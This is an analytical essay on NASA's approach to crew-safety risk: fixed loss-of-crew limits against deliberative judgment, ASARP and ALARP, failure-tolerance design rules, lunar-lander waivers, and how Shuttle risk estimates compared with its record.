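The new guidance puts much more weight on aggregate risk, the total chance of failing to meet an objective from all causes. NASA teams had tended to concentrate on individual risks, so the change addresses much the same weakness that the advisory panel complained about 18 years earlier. In 2024 Dezfuli and colleagues also told analysts to allow for unknown and underappreciated risks, using past experience as a guide. That could bring estimates closer to the real risk of a first flight.

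Teams have also changed how they rate individual risks. They used to place each one on a five-by-five grid of likelihood and severity, with the same definitions everywhere. Now the rating depends on how much risk is tolerable for the objective at stake. A 1 in 500 chance of losing the vehicle might be fine for a cheap robotic probe but alarming for a capsule with four people aboard.

NASA expects this approach to give its teams and partners the extra flexibility it thinks it needs as it buys more commercial spacecraft and services. In 2023 NASA created the post of Agency Risk Management Officer to coordinate the work and promote risk leadership. The 2024 guidance still leaves room for judgment. NASA's *Updated Handbook Takes a Comprehensive and Integrated Approach to Risk Management* (2025) says it is not "a rigid set of rules".

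Even so, the risk posture brings this view somewhat closer to a fixed limit. In 2010, the people deliberating set the tolerances, with the decision-maker's agreement, and could adjust them as they went. By 2024, senior leaders were supposed to set the limits of acceptable risk, and managers had flexibility within them. These limits are more constraining if leaders state the posture precisely and are slow to revise it.

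### Whether deliberation just justifies a choice already made

Critics can object that a process with this much discretion will support whatever the person in charge already wants. A manager who prefers design A can give it the better promised performance just by arguing for a 30% tolerance instead of 20%, without falsifying any calculation.

The 2010 guidance by Dezfuli and colleagues lets such a manager choose by any method, including "solitary reflection", and change the tolerances that the group has set. Its Planet X example includes such a change. At the agreed tolerance of 10%, the team could commit to only 4.9 months of data from the aerocapture design with advanced instruments, short of the required six. The team calculated that a tolerance of 12% would raise that to six months and decided that 12% was "not significantly different from 10%". That is reasonable by itself, but someone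 could say the same about moving from 12% to 14%.

In the example, the team showed the decision-maker both results, and the design was later eliminated because of its cost. This openness is the main safeguard. Dezfuli and colleagues ask teams to test a range of tolerances, which would show that the case for A depends on accepting more than about a 27% chance of missing the commitment. They also want a written list of pros and cons that records disagreements, and they say the decision-maker should be able to see the full ranges behind any summary. NASA's independent technical authorities must also concur. The decision-maker's reasons go into a Risk-Informed Selection Report, which NASA keeps with the analysis so both can be reviewed later.

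Dezfuli and colleagues also warn that people often anchor on the first figure they hear, look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and continue failing projects because of what they have spent. A structured debate should help with these honest mistakes.

The safeguards are less effective against a manager who has already decided and knows how to complete the required paperwork. They make a rationalization easier to detect, but someone still has to read the report and be in a position to object. Setting the risk tolerance before anyone knows which design it favors would help more. Senior leaders could do that by setting a risk posture in advance, although they may be under the same pressure to fly as the manager.

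Defenders of deliberation can answer that a fixed limit doesn't remove the pressure. If the limit is 1 in 270 and a capsule can't fly at 1 in 269, everyone who wants it to fly has a reason to look for more favorable values among the model's hundreds of uncertain inputs. The rescue assumption in the Commercial Crew requirements shows how much one input can matter. An official who can accept a risk of 1 in 200 and explain why has less reason to want an estimate of 1 in 270.

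## The view that NASA needs a fixed limit on crew risk, with a goal beyond it

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel supported risk-informed safety but wanted NASA to say in advance how much risk was acceptable. It asked for this in 2009, after NASA had revised its human-rating rules. Developers following the earlier rules made a spacecraft safe mainly by including backups for equipment that might fail. The revised rules called for them to analyze the risks and use the results to decide how much backup the design needed.

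In recommendation 2009-01-02a, which Groen reproduces, the panel applauded this change. It thought engineers who looked for risks early could find designs that were safer, more efficient, or both. But the panel said the approach would work "only if a common understanding of 'sufficiently safe' exists", and NASA had left that judgment to each program.

### What the panel asked for

The panel worried that different developers would settle on different levels of acceptable risk. For example, one company might accept a 1 in 100 chance of losing the crew, while another accepts only 1 in 400. Both would have followed NASA's process, but astronauts on the first company's capsule would face four times the risk. The panel thought this could be especially troublesome with vehicles from outside NASA, such as those of private companies or other countries.

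It therefore asked NASA to set the acceptable levels of risk itself, with confidence intervals, for each category of activity, and to share them with anyone who might build a spacecraft for its astronauts. It suggested starting from the thresholds of Constellation, the Moon program that NASA later cancelled. That may be why the figure 1 in 270 appears in accounts of both Constellation and Commercial Crew.

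The case for a limit became stronger as NASA began to buy flights as a service. Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2021), in *Modernizing NASA's Space Flight Safety and Mission Success (S&MS) Assurance Framework*, point out that NASA does not oversee the design and testing of the vehicles used for these flights as it did for its own. They want NASA to specify the level of safety it expects and let the company choose how to reach it. If NASA neither directs the design nor specifies a level of safety, it has little basis for holding the company accountable.

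People can support a fixed limit without believing that it comes from science. In 2013 the panel warned of "risk accretion" in several NASA programs, including Commercial Crew and the space station. According to Dezfuli and colleagues, it said that deciding how much risk to tolerate meant weighing cost, schedule, national prestige, public opinion and ethics, among other things. Supporters of deliberation would agree. The two sides disagree mostly about when to weigh these factors. On the fixed-limit view, NASA should do so when it sets the limit, and not again after a design has missed it, when everyone involved has a reason to be lenient.

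Setting a numeric limit early also changes what engineers do. Groen, whose office promoted the policy, reported in 2011 that it was leading programs, to varying degrees, to consider the total risk to the crew and how early design choices would affect it. Programs also had to consider whether traditional design rules suited new kinds of mission. He acknowledged that the policy had created technical and organizational problems too.

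### The threshold, the requirement and the goal

NASA responded with the threshold and the goal, which divide crew risk into three regions. It set both for flights to the space station in a 2011 decision memorandum. The table takes its labels from Groen and its duties from both Groen and the 2014 paper by Dezfuli and colleagues.

| Crew risk | NASA's label | What the program has to do |
|---|---|---|
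| Worse than the threshold | Intolerable | Reduce the risk before NASA accepts the system |
| Between the threshold and the goal | Safety improvement regime | Keep a program of safety upgrades going for as long as the goal is unmet |
| Better than the goal | Acceptable for the long term | Maintain that level, and still make any improvement that is reasonably practicable |

In principle, NASA would not fly crew on a design that remains in the intolerable region, although it could still change the design, the mission or the threshold.

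A risk between the limit and the goal is tolerable only if the program keeps working to reduce it. *1 in 30* overlooks this condition when it describes NASA's 1 in 270 as "acceptable / par for the course". In this scheme, a risk is acceptable for the long term only once it is lower than the goal.

The program requirement should also tighten as a vehicle matures, even though the margin for unforeseen accidents shrinks. In the earlier example, a threshold of 0.010 and a margin of 0.006 left 0.004 for the calculated risk. Suppose the goal is 0.002 (1 in 500), and by the time the vehicle is mature, its flights have exposed enough hidden flaws for a margin of 0.0005 to suffice. The calculated risk can then be no more than 0.0015 (about 1 in 667).

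In this example, the total risk falls by 0.008, and more than two thirds of the reduction comes from the smaller margin. Most of the program's improvement would therefore come from finding and fixing flaws missing from the original model. A team that worked only on the largest risks in its model could lower its calculated risk considerably and still be far from the goal.

For station flights, the program requirement was a mean risk of 1 in 270 over the 210-day mission. NASA also set a limit of 1 in 500 for ascent and entry. In a 2011 interview reprinted by Boing Boing, Ed Mango said the limit applied to each phase separately, but the 2017 requirements applied it to the two combined. Both figures are requirements that companies must build to, so neither should be read as NASA's threshold or long-term goal. Under NASA's scheme, the threshold should be looser than the requirement and the goal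 stricter.

The 1 in 270 figure probably didn't come from subtracting a margin, though. Under NASA's human-rating rules, programs were supposed to derive such requirements from the agency's thresholds and goals. But the 2010 certification requirements quoted in *1 in 30* already contained the figure, the year before the decision memorandum. Officials may have had drafts of the thresholds by then, or may have taken the number from Constellation, as the panel had suggested.

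### How certain NASA should be that a vehicle meets the limit

The panel's request for confidence intervals addressed another possible disagreement between developers. Two companies might both accept a limit of 1 in 270, but one might be satisfied if its best estimate fell within the limit, while the other might want to be nearly sure of meeting it.

The human-rating rules that Groen quotes dealt with this by requiring a degree of certainty as well as a limit. A complete requirement might be a 90% probability that the risk is no worse than 1 in 270. The capsule described earlier, with a mean risk of exactly 1 in 270, had only about a two-thirds chance of being within the limit. If its designers remained as uncertain about its risk as before, they would have to lower the mean risk to about 1 in 570 to reach 90%.

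NASA used the mean for station flights, so the companies never had to show that degree of certainty. The panel got its numeric limit, but without a required confidence level that astronauts could have used to judge how far to trust the number.

### As safe as reasonably practicable

A limit alone gives a company no reason to improve safety once it has met the limit. Under the first volume of the *System Safety Handbook* (NASA, 2011), a system is therefore adequately safe only if it meets the minimum tolerable level of safety and is also "as safe as reasonably practicable" (ASARP).

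Dezfuli and colleagues defend the extra duty on ethical grounds, arguing that it is hard to justify accepting a risk that someone could easily reduce. If a cheap software change would reduce a capsule's risk from 1 in 600 to 1 in 700, the program should make it, even though the capsule is already better than its goal of 1 in 500.

A program can also satisfy ASARP, having made every reasonable improvement, but still fall short of the minimum level and be in the intolerable region. Further work would require sacrifices out of proportion to the gain, so NASA has to give up the mission, find a very different way of doing it, or tolerate more risk. The fixed limit matters most in this case, because without it the program could justify flying by saying it had done its best.

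To judge whether a design is ASARP, officials compare it with the alternatives. They discard any design if another is safer and no worse in cost, schedule or technical performance. Among the remaining designs, a safer one is always worse in at least one of those respects, so officials ask whether the next improvement in safety would require a disproportionate sacrifice. Dezfuli and colleagues admit that the boundary isn't sharp, that several designs may qualify, and that the decision requires judgment.

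They do limit that judgment by requiring officials to give safety more weight than cost, schedule or technical performance when choosing between designs. This is firmer than NASA's 2010 decision guidance, which left officials free to weigh objectives. The requirement's wording still leaves open whether cost, schedule and technical performance together could outweigh safety.

NASA also asks for evidence beyond the calculated risk. The company builds a "risk-informed safety case", an argument that supports claims about safety with test results, analysis and operating experience. Under the approach Dezfuli and colleagues describe, the company must show that it meets the requirement, and the NASA program must show that the requirement allows enough for unforeseen accidents. A level of management above the program then judges both claims.

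### How the scheme compares with British ALARP

ASARP is closely related to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a principle of British health and safety law. British regulators also divide risks into three regions. Some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefit, some are tolerable if the people responsible have reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable, and some are low enough that regulators don't usually press for further reductions.

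Unlike the tolerable region under ALARP, NASA's middle region should shrink. According to Dezfuli and colleagues, the minimum tolerable level of safety rises from the threshold toward the goal over the life of a program. A risk that NASA tolerates on a vehicle's first flight could therefore be intolerable on its fiftieth, even if the vehicle hasn't become more dangerous. Under ALARP, an operator can stay in the tolerable region indefinitely if every further improvement would cost far too much.

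British employers, however, owe their duty under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, and an outside regulator can prosecute those who neglect it. NASA sets its own limits, judges its own programs and decides what counts as practicable. The advisory panel can object in public, but it can't take NASA to court.

### An alternative based on expected value

"Disproportionate" is a vague word, and critics of ALARP complain that it leads to waste. Chris Everett, who helped write the 2014 and 2021 papers on NASA's scheme, quotes one such criticism in *An Expected Value Approach to "As Safe as Reasonably Practicable"* (2026). *What Future for the ALARA Principle?*, the February 2026 article he quotes, argues that ALARP leads people to add measures "far beyond the 'reasonable' definition" and stifles innovation. (ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable", is the American nuclear industry's version.)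 Everett doesn't test the criticism, but he offers a more exact definition of ASARP.

He starts from standard decision analysis, which has no place for ASARP or even for a limit on tolerable risk. An analyst puts a money value on every outcome and chooses the option with the highest expected value. If a failure loses both the crew and the mission, that value is:

Expected value = P × R − C − (1 − P) × L

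P is the chance of success, R is the value of what the mission would achieve, C is the cost, and L is the value placed on the lives at risk. L is a problem because the US Department of Health and Human Services values a statistical life at between $6.2 million and $20.3 million, with a central figure of $13.4 million, and the best design can depend on which figure the analyst chooses. Everett also thinks that putting any price on astronauts' lives conflicts with NASA's commitment to put their safety first.

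His solution is to work backward. For each design, he finds the value of L at which the mission would only just be worth flying:

Break-even L = (P × R − C) / (1 − P)

The design with the highest break-even value is ASARP. If the crew's lives were worth exactly that much, every other design would do more harm than good. The table applies the method to three invented designs for a crew of four, on a mission worth $10 billion if it succeeds.

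| Design (illustrative) | Cost | Risk | Expected value at $13.4 million per life | Break-even value of the crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4 billion | 1 in 100 | $5.90 billion | $590 billion |
| B | $5 billion | 1 in 250 | $4.96 billion | $1,240 billion |
| C | $8 billion | 1 in 400 | $1.97 billion | $790 billion |

Standard decision analysis favors A, the most dangerous design. B would become the better choice only if an analyst valued the four astronauts' lives at about $157 billion in total, or $39 billion each. By Everett's method, B is ASARP, and the analyst doesn't have to put a dollar value on an astronaut's life.

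The method is also less demanding than one version of ASARP in the 2014 paper, under which a design qualifies if it is as safe as possible without becoming intolerable in cost or some other respect. If NASA could only just tolerate a cost of $8 billion, it would choose C under that version. Everett says his method doesn't require NASA to pursue safety until cost or another factor is barely tolerable.

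His description of the chosen design as the safest that anyone could rationally justify may be true of his own example, but it isn't true in general. C is safer than B, and it would be worth flying if the crew were valued at anything below $790 billion.

The method also shifts the argument from the value of lives to the value of the mission. If success were worth $20 billion instead of $10 billion, C would have the highest break-even value. C becomes the highest at $13 billion, and few people could say with confidence whether a Moon landing is worth more or less than that. Everett suggests repeating the calculation across a range of plausible values, which would at least show when the choice depends on the value used.

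His method could replace only the ASARP half of NASA's definition. It identifies the best available design, even if all the designs are bad, and he leaves whether the risk is tolerable to a separate test. Someone who wants a fixed limit could therefore adopt the method without giving anything up.

### Whether anything forces a program to improve

The duty to keep improving is the most distinctive part of NASA's scheme and the hardest to enforce. Dezfuli and colleagues note that NASA's directive doesn't specify how quickly the tolerable level should move from the threshold to the goal. A program only has to pursue improvement "proactively" until it reaches the goal.

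Suppose a vehicle starts with a 1 in 100 risk of losing its crew, and its program reduces that risk by 5% a year. Reaching a goal of 1 in 500 would take about 31 years, roughly as long as the Shuttle flew. An official could never show during that time that the program had broken the rule, because it would have been improving all along.

The program requirement is firmer, but it can also be changed. Suppose engineers discover a new way the crew could be lost, which raises the calculated risk in the earlier example from 0.004 to 0.005, above the limit. The program should first try to fix the problem. If it can't, Dezfuli and colleagues would let higher management loosen the requirement, provided changes in the program or the organization justify a smaller margin for unforeseen accidents.

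This can be legitimate, since the threshold of 0.010 does not change. But the margin is an estimate of unknown risk, so it is hard to prove that a manager has cut it too far. After six such discoveries and six cuts of 0.001, no margin would be left, and the program could still claim to be within the threshold.

Under NASA's policy directive on safety and mission success, the head of the responsible mission directorate defines the acceptable levels of risk for crews, and the Administrator approves them. This is better than letting each program choose its own levels, which the panel feared in 2009. But the directorate head also runs the part of NASA that has an interest in flying. In 2021, 12 years after the panel's recommendation, Dezfuli and colleagues still listed the need to specify acceptable risk levels among the reasons for a new safety framework. They also accepted that if no workable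 design could meet NASA's objectives, NASA would have to relax an objective or some other constraint.

Enforcing a limit also requires agreement on how to measure the risk. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office found that NASA had no consistent approach for assessing the loss-of-crew figure in Commercial Crew. A company that failed under one method could reasonably ask why NASA hadn't used another.

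NASA must also have another way to get crews to the station if it rejects a spacecraft for exceeding the limit. GAO reported that NASA had seats on Russia's Soyuz spacecraft only through November 2019, and no contingency plan for uninterrupted access to the station after that. If both American capsules had slightly exceeded the limit, enforcing it could have left the station without an American crew.

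The limit has the most force early on, when NASA is choosing what to buy and still has other options. After that, fulfilling the duty to improve depends largely on the people running the program. NASA could strengthen that duty by writing a schedule into the contract, such as a limit of 1 in 250 for the first ten flights and 1 in 400 after that. The company would then have notice from the start that it couldn't keep flying the same design forever. But it would have little reason to believe NASA would enforce the schedule unless NASA had a second vehicle or was willing to stop flying for a while.

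## The view that design rules and engineering judgement come first

NASA can enforce a limit on crew risk only after someone has calculated the risk, but many of its safety rules need no such calculation. Under these rules, engineers give critical systems a backup, add an abort system and manual controls, build structures stronger than the expected loads require, and test the vehicle as the crew will fly it. People who put these rules first think they are the main reason crews survive, and that a loss-of-crew estimate is at best a check on them.

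Their main argument is that a risk model leaves out flaws nobody has found. A backup parachute can save the crew whatever went wrong with the first one, as long as the same problem doesn't affect both. By 2010, three rockets carrying crews had failed catastrophically on the pad or during ascent, according to NASA (2010). Two were Russian Soyuz rockets, and both crews survived because they had a robust abort system. The third was the Shuttle Challenger, whose crew died. The Shuttle could abort through nearly all of its climb, but only if enough of its main engines were running. Three accidents are a small sample, but the Soyuz designers didn't need to know the probability of either failure to protect the crew from it.

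They also argue that engineers can check a design rule. An inspector can confirm that a capsule has a second computer, then switch off the first and see whether the second takes over. *NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, a NASA presentation on the history of these rules, similarly argues for keeping some fixed design features because nobody can validate an analysis based on reliability alone.

### What one-failure tolerance requires

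*NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* (NASA, 2023) requires a crewed spacecraft to survive at least one failure without a catastrophic event. Catastrophic events include the unplanned loss of a major part of the vehicle that could have killed someone, even if nobody dies. A rocket explosion is therefore catastrophic even when the abort system saves the crew, so aborts don't count toward failure tolerance.

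Returning early can count as tolerating a failure if the crew use the normal systems. Suppose a capsule has two oxygen supplies and one fails. If the crew can return safely on the other, the capsule has tolerated the failure, although the mission is lost.

The rule applies to people as well as equipment. An astronaut or flight controller who presses the wrong switch once must not cause a catastrophe. For Commercial Crew, NASA wanted this protection to hold even when one system had already failed. A capsule near the space station, or docked to it, had to withstand any two failures, any two operator errors, or one of each.

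Because identical backups can fail from a shared cause, NASA says that backups of a different design can work very well, as long as they are also physically separate. If two different systems draw power through the same conduit, a single cut through it disables both. Soyuz has a backup of a different design for re-entry, a simpler ballistic descent that it can use if it loses its main attitude control.

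### Parts that cannot have a backup

Because a spacecraft can't carry a spare hull, NASA exempts the primary structure, the walls of pressure vessels and pressurized lines from its failure tolerance requirements, provided engineers control the danger with approved standards and margins. Other hazards can be exempt only if the technical authorities and the director of Johnson Space Center agree. NASA lists radiation, orbital debris and the shape of the surfaces that protect a vehicle from the heat of flight as examples of hazards that engineers usually control through margins. Heat shields, including the one that caused concern before Artemis II, belong in this group.

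If a part has no backup, engineers have to show that it is very unlikely to fail. They can design it to carry much more than the expected load, control how the factory makes and handles it, and run accelerated tests to see how it wears out. They can also require government inspectors to check important features. If they analyze a part instead of testing it, they should compare the analysis with tests of hardware like the real part.

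These exemptions weaken the claim that design rules can work without probability. An engineer who makes a pressure vessel stronger is trying to lower its chance of bursting, even if nobody writes it down. And a capsule can comply with the failure tolerance rule while orbital debris remains a serious danger to its crew.

### From two failures to one

NASA used to require more, and the table, based on the NASA history, shows how three of the most disputed requirements changed. The 1998 version came from Johnson Space Center, and the later ones are revisions of NPR 8705.2, the agency's human-rating directive.

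| Version | Equipment failures to tolerate | Human errors to tolerate | Surviving a failed ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Two, or one where two was impractical | No requirement | Escape system that works 99% of the time |
| 2003 | Two | Two, or one error and one failure | Abort or escape, with no figure |
| 2005 (revision A) | Two, with exceptions | Two inadvertent actions, or one and a failure | Survival after any ascent failure |
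| 2008 (revision B) | At least one, with the level set by analysis | At least one inadvertent action | Abort after at least loss of thrust or loss of control |

Under revision A, designers started with protection against two failures and had to justify anything less. The 2008 change to revision B lowered the starting point to one failure and required designers to justify any further protection.

The pressure to change the rule came from Constellation. Its Orion capsule was too heavy, partly because separate teams had each given their systems three or four strings, meaning complete sets of equipment that could do the same job. After the change, Orion's designers began with tolerance of one failure and added further backups only with a justification for each system. They still ended up with tolerance of two failures in the most dangerous systems, including the avionics (the computers, data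 networks and sensors). In some other systems, they connected the strings so that the system could keep partly working after a second failure.

Engineers on Constellation had also found that a rocket's first backup improves reliability greatly and its second very little. Failures with a shared cause can explain this. Suppose each string, meaning the original system or one of its backups, fails on one mission in 100, and 2% of those failures come from a cause that disables every string at once. If the other failures are independent, adding one backup lowers the chance of losing every string from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,400, and adding a second lowers it only to about 1 in 5,000.

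| Strings (illustrative) | Chance that all of them fail | Reduction from the last string added |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | |
| Two | About 1 in 3,380 | 0.0097 |
| Three | About 1 in 4,980 | 0.0001 |

If the third string adds new ways to fail that carry a risk of 1 in 10,000, the three-string design is slightly more dangerous than the two-string design. Gerstenmaier worried about this happening when engineers add backups to improve a calculated risk, but it can also happen when they add backups to satisfy a rule.

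NASA's rules for software changed in a similar way. One software error could have made all four of the Shuttle's main computers fail, so NASA added a fifth with independently written code for ascent and re-entry. In 2003 it required independent backup software, and in 2008 it replaced that rule with a general requirement to control dangerous software behavior. Constellation's analysts then decided that the Ares rocket didn't need backup software because its flight was short and its code fairly simple. They kept it for Orion, along with manual controls that would let the crew breathe, communicate and manage essential power without any computer.

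By contrast, the abort requirement changed from a number to a design rule. In 1998 NASA wanted a better than 99% chance that crews would return safely over the life of a program. For a program of 50 flights, that means a risk of losing the crew of about 1 in 5,000 per flight. NASA removed the abort figures in 2003 because engineers found the conditions of an abort hard to quantify. Studies for the Orbital Space Plane, which NASA never built, had also suggested that 99% was probably unachievable.

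The latest version of the directive, revision C, took effect in July 2017. Its printed expiry date was July 2022, but a catalogue entry still listed it as active and current in June 2026. In December 2023, NASA approved a separate standard, NASA-STD-8719.29, to hold the technical requirements because its rules no longer allow them in directives. NASA copied the requirements unchanged and deferred many comments from its own experts to a future revision that would suit its Moon and Mars plans and its newer commercial partnerships.

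### The calculated risk as one "element of the case"

In paragraph 3.2.2 of Revision B, which Groen reproduces, NASA required spacecraft to meet probabilistic safety criteria. It also added the sentence that supporters of this view find most useful, explaining that because the calculations rest on assumptions, meeting the criteria "can only be an element of the case" for safety.

Under NASA's wording, a capsule must meet the numeric limit, but meeting it isn't sufficient. If the limit is 1 in 270, a builder can't use a calculated risk of losing the crew of 1 in 300 to excuse a missing backup. A capsule that has every backup but a calculated risk of 1 in 200 still fails a binding requirement.

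In its 2023 standard, NASA keeps the wording and lists five things to consider: the main sources of risk, the controls on each hazard, how well the crew could survive an accident, a specific justification for any fast-moving phase of flight that has no backup or abort, and, last, the calculated risk and its uncertainty.

NASA is just as cautious about its design rules. In 2010, it told Commercial Crew companies that meeting its technical requirements would not guarantee a safe system, and that the loss-of-crew limits gave designers a basis for deciding how much failure tolerance to include. An engineer can therefore insist on a first backup on principle, but will probably have to argue for a second one partly from the calculated risk.

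### When a rule and a number disagree

Suppose a company can release a parachute in two ways. One uses a pair of identical electronic releases. Each fails once in 1,000 uses, and 10% of those failures have a cause that disables both, so the pair fails about once in 9,900 uses. The other uses a single mechanical release that fails once in 50,000 uses. On a simple reading of the rule, only the pair passes, although the single release is about five times as reliable.

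A supporter of the rule would question the evidence for the figure of 1 in 50,000. Showing it with 95% confidence would take about 150,000 tests without a failure, and no space program will run that many on a parachute release. If the true figure is 1 in 5,000, the pair is the safer choice.

But the case for the pair also depends on a guess about how many failures have a shared cause. If half do, instead of a tenth, the pair fails about once in 2,000 uses. An inspector can see that there are two releases, but not whether both contain the same manufacturing defect.

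NASA tries to address both problems by allowing engineering judgment. It says that redundancy alone doesn't meet the intent of its rule, and it lets engineers argue that a system without redundancy is good enough. The program and the technical authorities have to agree on which failures to consider and how different the backups should be. This is sensible, but it makes the rule much less fixed than "one failure must not kill the crew" suggests, because two competent teams could reach different conclusions about the same parachute.

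### The lander's elevator

SpaceX's lunar lander, a version of its Starship rocket, raises this kind of problem. The crew cabin is near the top, about 115 feet above the lunar surface, and astronauts will travel to and from it in an external elevator. In the March 2026 report on the landers, NASA's inspector general found that astronauts would have no other way back in if the elevator failed, Spaceflight Now reported. Astronauts on Blue Origin's lander will have to climb only about six feet.

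The Space Review's *The Mars Tax*, an opinion essay critical of Starship, concludes that the elevator fails NASA's requirement to tolerate a single failure. The passages it quotes from the inspector general's report stop short of that conclusion. SpaceX plans redundant mechanisms, so the elevator might well survive the loss of one motor, but a bent rail could stop it however many motors it has. Whether the design meets the requirement depends on which failures NASA decides to count. NASA is worried enough to track the elevator as a top risk and to work with SpaceX on finding another way into the vehicle.

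A risk model could make the elevator look acceptable. If the elevator had a 1 in 2,000 chance of stranding the crew on each of four moonwalks, it would add about 1 in 500 to the risk of the mission. That is only 8% of the 1 in 40 risk that NASA will tolerate for lunar operations. According to New Space Economy's summary of the inspector general's report, current estimates show Starship meeting both that threshold and the 1 in 30 threshold for the whole mission. If so, the lander meets the numeric thresholds while its compliance with the design rule is still in doubt.

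The estimate for the elevator will also have little flight evidence behind it. NASA astronauts have tried a reduced-scale mockup from NASA and SpaceX, but the lander's uncrewed test landing on the Moon doesn't have to include an elevator. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) quotes the inspector general's complaint that NASA will lose the chance to see how the elevator works on a tilted lander. Parts of the landing region slope by up to 20 degrees, and NASA's limit for the lander's tilt is 8 degrees.

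"Test like you fly" is the engineering principle that a test vehicle should be as close as possible to the one that will carry people. The uncrewed landers can also leave out life support and airlocks. This will make them lighter, so they will need less propellant, and the tests won't fully exercise the in-space refueling that a crewed landing depends on. Lunar dust clogged filters and stuck to seals during Apollo, and NASA won't learn from these flights how it affects the new life support equipment. NASA officials told the inspector general that they had left out life support after weighing risk, cost and schedule.

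Supporters of deliberation want officials to make this sort of trade. An engineer who puts testing first would object that the officials were giving up the evidence they needed to make it well.

### Manual control and the Crew Dragon waiver

Manual control means the crew can bypass the automatic guidance and steer the spacecraft themselves. Under its Commercial Crew rules, NASA would not accept a system that only let astronauts choose among options the computer offered. It made an exception for roughly the first 100,000 feet of ascent, where a pilot could hardly depart from the computer's guidance without overstressing the vehicle.

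SpacePolicyOnline reports that the inspector general found the risk was getting worse in the dispute between NASA and SpaceX over Starship's controls. The inspector general warned that automation could become the only way to land if the two sides don't settle the dispute before the critical design review. SpaceX might then ask for a waiver to protect the schedule. Blue Origin had not yet made its main decisions about manual control.

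NASA has waived the requirement before, for SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule, and that decision has worked out well so far. NASA OIG's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* counts 12 crewed missions since NASA certified the capsule in 2020, and Tribou, in *NASA audit raises concerns about astronaut safety*, reports that Dragon has made all its station dockings automatically. Boeing's Starliner did have manual control, as the rule requires, but its overall record is worse, and NASA put its 2024 test flight in the agency's most serious class of mishap. Manual control probably did help the astronauts cope with failed thrusters on that flight.

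The Dragon waiver is weak support for a Starship waiver. SpaceX had flown the cargo version of Dragon for years before it carried astronauts, and the lunar lander will have nothing like that history. If the lander's automatic system crashed on one landing in three, a single uncrewed test would still have a two-in-three chance of success. A capsule that has trouble docking can usually back away and try again, but a lander close to the ground has very little time. According to The Space Review, the crews of all six Apollo landings used manual control.

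Manual control also has dangers, because a pilot could take over from a computer that was working properly and crash. The protection it offers depends on training, and the same essay cites a 2025 warning from the Government Accountability Office that delays to Starship could leave astronauts without enough time or facilities to learn its controls. NASA has agreed to review the Dragon waiver for lessons that apply to the landers.

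### Comparing one waiver with another

Critics of this view can argue that NASA relaxes design rules as readily as numeric limits. NASA reduced the number of failures Orion had to tolerate from two to one when the spacecraft was too heavy, and it waived the manual control requirement for Dragon. A company that expects a waiver has little reason to work hard on a backup, just as it has little reason to work hard on lowering its calculated risk if it expects a looser limit.

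One advantage of rules is that a waiver is much easier to notice than a change to one input of a risk model. When NASA waives the requirement for manual control, for example, anyone can see what the crew will have to do without.

The harder objection to answer is that a list of waivers doesn't show which one matters most. Suppose a lander needs three waivers. The first is for having no second way in, which adds the 1 in 500 risk from the elevator example. The second is for having no manual control, when the automatic system fails on one landing in 100 and a pilot could have saved half of those. The third is for a valve without a backup.

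| Waiver (illustrative) | Added risk to the crew | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| No manual control | 1 in 200 | 71% |
| No second way in | 1 in 500 | 28% |
| Valve without a backup | 1 in 20,000 | Less than 1% |

Without the middle column, a manager might spend the remaining time and money on the valve because it is the easiest to fix. The waiver count would drop from three to two, but the crew would be hardly any safer. The count also leaves out parts that NASA handles through approved margins, since NASA says accepting those margins avoids the need for waivers.

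Supporters of design rules can reply that these figures are mostly judgment. If a pilot could save only one failed landing in ten, the lack of manual control would add 1 in 1,000, and the elevator would become the bigger problem. But the valve would stay last even if it were ten times as likely to fail as the analysts thought, so rough estimates are good enough to show that the valve can wait, though not to decide between the elevator and the controls. NASA already collects the information needed for such a comparison, since the certification package it specified for Commercial Crew includes a list of waivers and a ranking of the risks to the crew.

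## Whether loss-of-crew estimates are accurate enough to serve as limits

Rough estimates are enough to rank one waiver above another, because the order stays the same if every figure is too low by the same factor. Enforcing a limit takes more accuracy, because a capsule with a calculated risk of 1 in 300 would pass a limit of 1 in 270 even if its true risk were 1 in 60, well over the limit.

People who work with loss-of-crew figures know they are estimates rather than measurements. In 2015 NASA's advisory panel described loss of crew in its minutes as "a theoretical number, evaluated by a probabilistic risk assessment", according to NASASpaceflight's *NASA evaluating CCP Loss Of Crew and Mishap procedures* (2015). The Space Shuttle flew 135 times and lost two crews, so its history is the best check on how far an estimate can be from the actual rate of loss.

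### The Shuttle's estimates and its record

Predictions of the Shuttle's risk varied widely. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports two early analyses, one by Wiggins that gave between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and one by Weatherwax that gave 1 in 35. The pre-flight projection was around 1 in 10,000, according to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's 2010 minutes.

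Accounts of what managers believed also conflict. According to a Florida Today report quoted in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011), managers at first thought the risk was 1 in 100,000, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. But NASA's inspector general, quoted in *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* (Wall, 2026), says managers believed the risk was 1 in 100. Managers may have changed their minds as the program went on.

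| Shuttle figure | What it is | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Around 1 in 10,000 | Projection before the first flight | Advisory panel |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Wiggins's early analysis | Benjamin and colleagues |
| 1 in 35 | Weatherwax's early analysis | Benjamin and colleagues |
| 1 in 100,000 | Managers' belief when flights began | Pearlman |
| 1 in 100 | Managers' belief, probably later | Wall |
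| 1 in 9, then 1 in 10 | Hindsight estimate for flights 1 to 9, then 10 to 25 | Pearlman |
| 1 in 90 | Estimate at retirement | Pearlman |
| 2 in 135, or about 1 in 68 | Observed losses | Flight record |

The space shuttle lost two crews in 135 flights, which rules out the most optimistic risk figures. If the risk had been 1 in 10,000 on every flight, the chance of losing two or more crews would have been about 1 in 11,000. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been less than one in a million.

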